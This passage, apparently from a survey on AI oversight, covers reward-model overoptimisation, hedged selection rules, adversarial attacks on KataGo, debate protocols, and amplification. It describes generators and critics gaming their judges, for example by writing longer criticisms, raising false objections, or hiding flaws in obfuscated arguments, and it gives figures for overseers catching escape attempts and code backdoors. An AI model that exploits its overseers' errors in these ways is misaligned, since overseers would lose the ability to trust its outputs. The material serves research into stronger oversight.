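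How much self-preference harms selection depends on where the candidates come from. If one model wrote all of them and the judge adds the same bonus to each, their order stays the same and best-of-N picks the same answer. If the judge instead accepts or rejects each answer, the bonus makes it accept more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. With candidates from several sources, the bonus can make the judge choose its own answer over a better one. The bonus would do the most damage if it were largest for the model's most typical answers, because these include its most common mistakes, and asking the same judge again would only confirm them.

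## What happens when candidates are optimised against the verifier?

Most of the verifier errors described so far were accidents, such as a test that missed a bug. Best-of-N selection exploits such errors by favouring answers that the verifier overrates. Training goes further by rewarding the generator for these answers, so it learns to write more of them. True quality can then fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

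### A large model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation requires a true quality score for a huge number of answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, which picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

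The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain over a single answer followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd), with d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N).

The expression under the square root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the selected answers differ from what the generator normally writes. The constants α and β depend on the verifier. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The table uses invented values, with α = 1, to show how much β matters.

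| Samples | d | Gain if β = 0.25 | Gain if β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 1.84 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 0.38 | 1.98 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

With the higher β, the gain peaks at about 150 samples and falls to zero by 24 million. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so with a larger verifier, quality declined only after more selection. The actual shift is less regular than the table shows because α also changed with size.

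The formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors a higher score always means higher expected quality.

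### Sampling compared with training

Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator itself to earn higher scores. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time following d(α − β log d), but that formula fails very close to d = 0.

Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further from its original behaviour than best-of-N did before the gold score peaked. Even 60,000 samples in best-of-N give a divergence of only about 10. The two methods look more alike when compared at the same reward-model score. On that comparison, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the reward-model and gold scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher. So training is not necessarily worse than sampling at a given level of optimisation, but it can easily take optimisation much further.

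A common safeguard is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues found that a stronger generator did not exploit the verifier any more than a weaker one did, which is mildly encouraging for weak overseers. The generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the verifier's score and the gold score was nearly the same for both. However, they tested only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the verifier. They expect that their formulas may break down for models that can.

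Another safeguard is to retrain the reward model on the generator's new answers as training proceeds. By their formula, splitting training into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes the gains from repeated retraining as diminishing. It reports that overoptimisation occurs across training methods and model sizes.

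### Verifiers with more data

Gao and colleagues found that more training data made the reward model more robust, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, answers vary in quality with standard deviation σ, and the verifier learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the divergence, the average gain can be at most

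σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the verifier knows nothing about the rest. The best it can do is pick the best relevant answer among those it has seen. Too few comparisons therefore limit the gain in much the same way as too few samples.

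The limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by 38%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of labelled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest verifier, growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but linear growth in M fitted far worse. An overseer who wants to make good use of many more samples will therefore need many more labelled comparisons.

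### Accurate judges that train worse writers

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that choosing a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed set of test cases can favour the wrong one. They trained two kinds of AI judge to choose the better of two short stories. One kind wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the other gave its verdict directly. On a fixed set of stories written by people, the reasoning judges agreed with a gold judge of 32 billion parameters more often than the direct judges did.

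Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train story-writing models. The writer repeatedly produced two stories, the judge picked one, and training made the writer more likely to produce stories like it. The gold judge rated the writer trained with the direct judge higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judges and writers had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained with the direct judge peaked at 961 Elo. The writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a writer reached with a reasoning judge that had no special training.

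Reasoning judges did better than direct ones on the hard pairs of solutions described earlier, but the generator of those solutions was not learning from the judge. Here the writer kept changing, so the judge had to assess stories increasingly unlike those in the accuracy test.

The comparison may be unfair to the reasoning judges, though. Like the direct judges, the gold judge gave its verdicts directly, came from the same model family and learned by the same method, so it may share some of their mistakes. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also found that training with larger judges generally produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. The pattern was clearest for the direct judges.

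### Choosing less greedily

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, the system can use a different selection rule from best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring answer. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that verifier errors can lower the quality of the answer best-of-N selects by as much as √N × ε, ignoring constant factors, where ε is the verifier's root-mean-square error over the generator's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 could therefore lower quality by about 0.1 with 100 samples, and by the whole scale with 10,000. The loss comes from large errors on very rare answers, like those discussed earlier.

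Huang and colleagues propose choosing at random among the answers that score above a threshold, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. Their rule limits how much selection can raise the probability of any answer. If the limit is a factor of 20, an answer that the generator writes once in 10,000 attempts can be submitted at most once in 500, however high its score. They prove that, with the right setting, the rule gives the best possible guarantee for a given average error, and that drawing more samples doesn't weaken it.

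They compared the two rules on GSM8K problems, using up to 8,192 answers per problem from the small model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Limited selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
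| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The new rule prevented the damage from the weakest verifier but was no better than best-of-N with the two strongest verifiers. Replacing OASST with Llama-RM helped almost three times as much as changing the rule. The comparison slightly favours the new rule, because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting for each case but kept the number of samples for best-of-N fixed.

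In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When the prediction is far off, the answer is probably unusual, so the system subtracts a penalty from the answer's score. The table shows accuracy with OASST as the reward model and answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

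| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, 512 samples | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The reward model's scores evidently did more harm than good on these tasks, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty would help a reasonably good verifier. The penalty could also discard rare but excellent answers, which people may want when they oversee a system more capable than themselves.

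A third option is to stop sampling at the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare overoptimisation to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated the item's value. Their method, HedgeTune, uses a set of answers with both verifier scores and true scores to estimate the best number of samples. They tested it on simulated rewards, where the verifier was wrong only about the top few per cent of answers. For trained reward models, they used ordinary parameter search to find the peak.

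The method relies on a theorem that, as N grows, average true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. This holds if quality rises with the verifier's score up to some point and falls after it, but it doesn't hold for every verifier. Suppose the lowest-scoring 90% of answers are correct, the next 9.9% are wrong, the next 0.099% are correct and the top 0.001% are wrong. Best-of-N then succeeds 90% of the time with one sample, 7% with 30, 94% with 5,000 and almost never with a million. The theorem's condition may be common, but a first decline in quality doesn't prove that more samples can only make things worse.

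The need for true scores is a bigger obstacle for a weak overseer. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a more powerful but expensive judge, which helps only if such a judge exists.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

An opponent in a game can also search for an evaluator's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which has the same basic design as AlphaZero. The opponents could see how KataGo's network responded to any position, but not its weights.

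Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by exploiting how a game ends. A simple hand-written rule stopped it completely. They then trained a second attacker with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It exploited a different weakness: KataGo misjudges the safety of certain large groups of stones. The attacker used 600 simulations per move throughout.

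| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, network only | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the disaster, often just one move before. Deeper search helps because it can reach positions where the loss is obvious. But at 10 million simulations, a move takes over an hour even on a high-end home computer.

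The win rates suggest that each doubling of KataGo's search cuts the attacker's lead by roughly 40 Elo, since the lead falls from about 620 Elo at 4,096 simulations to about 160 at 10 million. At that rate, KataGo would need about four more doublings to match the attacker, and each move would then take more than 16 hours. These estimates are imprecise because the attacker's 72% score at 10 million simulations comes from only 50 games, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

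Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90% of games without help from a computer.

### What an Elo rating leaves out

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. These results form a cycle, so no set of Elo ratings can predict them all.

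KataGo's rating is still a good guide to its results against ordinary opponents, which try to play well in general. The rating reflects the evaluator's average quality over the positions that arise in those games. The attacker steers the game towards positions where the evaluator is at its worst, and a high average rating doesn't guarantee any minimum quality there. The engine exchange rates given earlier have the same limitation. A better evaluator worth 12 times the search against ordinary opponents could be worth much more or much less against an opponent trained to exploit it.

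Engels and colleagues also use Elo ratings to predict how often a weaker guard beats a stronger opponent in their oversight games. These predictions could be far too optimistic if the opponent has trained against that particular guard. For best-of-N with an ordinary generator, the overseer may only need to know how reliable the verifier's high scores are on that generator's answers. If training can change the generator, the overseer also has to consider the verifier's mistakes on answers that the generator doesn't yet write.

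### How well the defences held

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The old attacker soon won almost no games, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version, and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

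The table shows how each defended program did against an attacker trained or retrained to beat it.

| Defended program | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo retrained, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo retrained, May 2023 | 100,000 | 18% |
| KataGo retrained, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
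| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held completely. Most of the successful attacks exploited variations of the same weakness, which people find easy to avoid once they know about it. The vision transformer had the weakness too, so the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect the self-play training, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never meet a strategy that exposes its mistakes.

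The defences did make attacks harder, however. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker that had not taken part in them. It won 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Each doubling of the defender's search lowered the fresh attacker's strength by about 270 Elo, compared with about 40 for the original attacker. By then, the fresh attacker had used 1,401 days of computing on a single graphics processor and had stopped improving. The original attacker used 2,223 days but won 97% of its games against the undefended program at 4,096 simulations.

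More search by the defender also increases the compute needed to train an attacker, because the defender has to search in every practice game. When the defender searched four times as much, the fresh attacker needed slightly more than four times the training to reach a similar win rate. But the defender also has to do the extra search in every real game.

Which side has the advantage depends on which computation is counted. Training the final attacker from the nine rounds took 26% as much computation as the defender's entire training, and training the fresh attacker took less than 5%. Within the nine rounds, though, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them. A defender can therefore learn to beat a known attacker with relatively little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually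 make a Go program fully robust.

An overseer whose verdicts train a generator is more like the defender facing a fresh attacker, because the generator keeps adapting to the current verdicts. If a person had to give every verdict, the generator would get far fewer chances to find mistakes than the Go attackers had. But developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's verdicts, and a generator can test that model millions of times.

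## Can debate let a weak judge gain from more search?

A weak judge working alone has to find every mistake a stronger system makes. Debate adds a second strong system, which wins by exposing the first one's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the more useful true information. The debaters do the searching, so the judge might benefit from more search without becoming more able.

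### One path through the tree

A debate is a game tree with statements in place of moves. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes among the whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The true count is 172, but the judge can only add and test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so she has to overstate at least one. If she says 97 and 76, her opponent Bob disputes the second half, and Alice has to split that half too.

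Ten splits divide the range into 2^10 = 1,024 single numbers, the leaves of the tree. The debate reaches one of them, perhaps 1,001, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 143, and Alice loses. A judge who tested one number at random would find a single false entry about once in a thousand attempts, but Bob's choices lead the debate to it. Doubling the range adds one split, so a million numbers take about 20.

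Debates in ordinary language are less tidy. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, and the judge rules only on the last point in dispute. A debater loses by switching to a new argument, such as recommending Hawaii instead.

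### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues compared debate with direct checking for a judge that is an efficient algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one system supplies an answer with evidence and the judge checks all of it, the judge can settle the problems in a class called NP. With a debate, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

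The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation with about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it.

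Both results assume that the debaters play optimally, however much computation that takes, and that the judge applies the rules without error. The second assumption matters because the debaters choose what the judge sees. Suppose the judge always misjudges the same 1% of numbers. If Alice gives the true count of primes, a dishonest Bob can steer the debate to any of the 1,024 numbers. The chance that at least one of them fools the judge is

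1 − 0.99^1,024 ≈ 99.997%.

If the judge instead erred at random in 1% of rulings, Bob would win only one debate in a hundred. Nau's game trees had a similar problem, because a deeper search reached more positions that the evaluator might misjudge. Debate can avoid this problem if the last point is so much easier to judge than the original claim that the judge almost never gets it wrong.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues found that search by the debaters could greatly help a fixed, imperfect judge. The judge was a neural network that identified handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then an honest debater and a liar, who could both see the whole image, took turns revealing pixels, choosing each one with a Monte Carlo tree search of 10,000 simulations. The honest debater beat all nine possible lies on 88.9%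 of images.

The liar had to name a digit in advance and could not alter the pixels. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4%. Most debates between language models lack evidence that is as hard to fake as pixels are.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Optimal play is an unrealistic assumption, because a debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to find out that she is wrong. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which.

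If Bob guesses at every split, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying on the right path for ten splits, and a number this large needs about a thousand splits. Researchers call an argument whose flaw is this hard to find an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments also emerged in earlier debate experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. If the judge rewards Bob only for finding the flaw, Alice therefore benefits from hiding it well.

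One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in enough detail for the judge to check any part. But this gives up much of the benefit of debate, which is that the debaters have to spell out only the part in dispute.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, lets Bob express uncertainty instead. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly and loses the same amount if she didn't. Earlier rounds are scored by comparing Bob's estimates with one another, so he also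 loses points for contradicting himself.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob can reject the overall claim without contradicting himself, because his estimates imply that one of the ten subclaims is false. Hiding the flaw no longer helps Alice, since she can't show that Bob is wrong about any particular subclaim.

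Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average gain with computation comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answer to every subclaim that might come up and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that measures how stable the argument is. For example, a claim that a drug works because two-thirds of studies support it has ρ = 4, since overturning the majority would require a quarter of the supporting studies to be wrong.

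Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal from arguments with d rounds. A claim that is true only if both halves are true has ρ = 2, so ten rounds need about 1,024 debates, which is no better than having Bob choose halves at random. Prover-estimator debate works better if each claim rests on many pieces of evidence. With twelve studies at each step, eight favourable, ρ = 4, so three rounds cover 1,728 leaves but need only about 4³ = 64 debates. However, the proof's bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 69 billion when q is 12.

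If a correct argument is unstable, the method may reject it, which is safer than accepting a false one but makes the method less useful. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean. Their method also assumes that the judge's final rulings are correct. They prove that a suitable Bob exists, but constructing him as the proof does requires the true answers, so training would have to find his strategy some other way.

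The original version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### What happens when debaters get stronger?

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debates about short science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only the debate and quotations that a program had verified. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

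| Help for the judge | AI judge correct | Human judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues had debaters write several versions of each argument, and another model, which had not read the story, picked the most convincing. As this best-of-N selection made debaters more persuasive, the judge became more accurate. The same selection made the judge less accurate in consultancy, as in ordinary overoptimisation. In a debate, both sides use the extra samples, which in these experiments helped the side with the right answer more.

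Debaters based on GPT-4 Turbo stopped becoming more persuasive beyond 16 samples per argument, although the test with 32 also increased the randomness of their writing, which may have made it less persuasive. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, became much less accurate with more rounds.

The judge was right less often when the debaters could use only their own arguments, without verified quotations, because the liar could more easily invent a different story. The judge was also about as able as the debaters and lacked only information, whereas a person overseeing a much more capable system might have all the relevant text and still not understand it.

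Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested this harder case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their nine tasks included mathematics, logic and science questions for which the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On reading tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On text questions without a hidden passage, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro's gain could have been due to chance, and Gemma 7B did worse.

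More search by the debaters also helped less than it had with the stories. Choosing the best of four arguments appeared to raise the debaters' Elo ratings, which measure how often they persuade the judge, but it didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Three rounds of debate worked no better than one. Stronger debating models made the judge slightly more accurate, mainly on the reading tasks.

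Kenton and colleagues found a clearer advantage for debate when the stronger system chose which answer to defend. If it chose wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate than when it argued unopposed. Debate made judges somewhat less accurate when the system chose correctly. An overseer might accept that loss of accuracy, because mistakes that judges miss would become part of the training.

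The debaters in both studies had learned to be honest in earlier training, so they may have defended wrong answers less skilfully than a deceptive system would.

### Splitting a large gap into smaller ones

The outcome of a debate depends on the judge's ability as well as the debaters'. Engels and colleagues rate each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent in their oversight games. A single rating would not distinguish skill at detecting deception from skill at deceiving.

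They then relate these ratings to general ability, which they measure by how often people prefer a model's answers on the website Chatbot Arena. In their curve, skill in a particular game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. In debates about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed about the same. This is encouraging, but the experiment used only 20 questions, and the judges' ratings barely rose on another set of questions.

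Nested oversight is meant to bridge a large gap in ability with intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a 400-point gap in general ability, assuming both game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. In the first case, an overseer is rated 400 Elo higher than an equally able opponent. In the second, the overseer has no such advantage.

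| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |

Extra steps help only if the game favours the overseer enough to make up for the additional chances of failure. The calculation also assumes that each success makes the next overseer trustworthy and that failures at different steps are independent.

Using curves fitted to their own games, Engels and colleagues estimate a 51.7% success rate for debate at a 400-point gap, compared with 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in computer code, and 9.4% for stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulation. Debate has the highest rate of the four, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out, but that rate is only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Random play almost never wins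 the other three games.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject a true argument because they already believed something else. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew that a model was usually right. In their first study, 192 participants answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

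Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate on questions that GPT-4 got wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. More time to investigate therefore doesn't necessarily correct a judge's mistakes, because people can use the time to find support for what they already believe.

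Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, perhaps because they asked more about the harder questions. But people working with the model could also have done better partly because they answered what they knew and otherwise trusted the model, which is a poor strategy for catching a stronger system's mistakes.

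*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether debate can overcome false beliefs. In the experiments, 507 people and several AI models judged arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the exchange. The researchers designed the experiments so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

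| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people correct their answers, but it left them not much more accurate than guessing. Based on the exact percentages, about 92 people probably judged these debates, so their true accuracy afterwards could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%. Carro and colleagues also say the improvement carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but a change that small could easily be due to chance.

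The AI judges already knew most of the answers, which left less room for improvement. In most of the experiments, debate helped them less than it helped people, and sometimes it made them less accurate, though Claude Sonnet 4's decline could have been due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. A confidence-weighted vote raised human judges' accuracy from 46% to 65%, but no panel method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. When similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in a minority with the right answer switched more often than judges in a minority with the wrong one. The pattern reversed in more varied panels. Variety matters because debaters can learn to steer towards any mistake that all the judges share.

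### Training the debaters

Like any other generator, a debater can learn its judge's errors during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared debate training with ordinary training against an AI judge. Their model solved difficult mathematics problems, and a smaller, fixed model judged its answers. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise the solutions. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the share against the solver.

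Under ordinary training, the judge's scores kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. The best accuracy was 72.6% with ordinary training, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The later stability matters more than the two-point gain, because an overseer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

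With a less capable judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, but an extra round of debate, in which the solver replied to the criticism, compensated for this. Engine builders measure this kind of trade-off between search and judgement, but the experiment doesn't establish how much extra debate makes up for a given loss of judging ability. The gap in ability between the original judge and the model was also modest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, eight percentage points fewer than the model after debate training.

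Other 2026 experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe were less encouraging. Gould and colleagues used best-of-N selection in place of training and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic brought little further gain. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections.

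The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also learned to exploit the judge at first. It wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes, and a weaker judge is likely to need more explanation.

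## Can search improve the overseer itself?

Most of the limits described so far apply to an overseer whose judgement stays the same. AlphaZero's evaluator, by contrast, starts with random weights, and search helps turn it into one of the strongest evaluators in chess. If an overseer could improve in the same way, weak judgement at the start would not limit it permanently.

### How AlphaZero trains its evaluator

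As noted earlier, AlphaZero's policy improves by imitating its search. Silver and colleagues describe the full training loop, which runs through these steps.

| Step | What the program does | Source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Runs 800 simulations and turns the number of visits to each move into a probability | The network's estimates, plus the rules if a simulation reaches the end of a game |
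| Play | Picks a move using these probabilities, then searches again from the next position | The search |
| Score | Gives the finished game 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss | The rules, which supply ground truth |
| Train | Moves the policy towards the search probabilities and the value towards the result | The search and the result |

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

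(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the result, v is the value output's prediction, and the sum runs over the legal moves, with search probabilities π and policy probabilities p. Suppose the policy gave a move 10%, but the search spent 480 of its 800 simulations on it. Training then pushes the policy towards 60%. If the value output predicted 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the squared error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the prediction. Later searches start from these better estimates and produce better targets in turn. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games this way in nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four.

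The search probabilities come mostly from the network's own value estimates, so a network trained only on them could keep reinforcing the same mistake. The result of each game corrects this imperfectly. A player can lose a winning position through a later blunder, so the result may be a misleading label for an early position. The labels become more accurate as the players blunder less, but self-play can still miss mistakes that neither side can exploit, as KataGo's losses to weak opponents showed.

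### Amplification and distillation

Unlike games, most questions people want AI to answer have no rules for scoring the result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar loop that works without such a score. In the amplification step, a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. In the distillation step, the model learns to give the combined answer directly. The person then has better assistants for the next round.

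Suppose a person wants to judge whether a hundred-page design is safe. At first the model answers at random, so the person can settle only simple points, such as whether one part can bear a given load. Once the model learns to answer those, the person can combine several of its answers to judge a whole component, and the model learns to do that too. If every question splits into five and the model learns one level per round, an answer after four rounds represents 5⁴ = 625 simple ones. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

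Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

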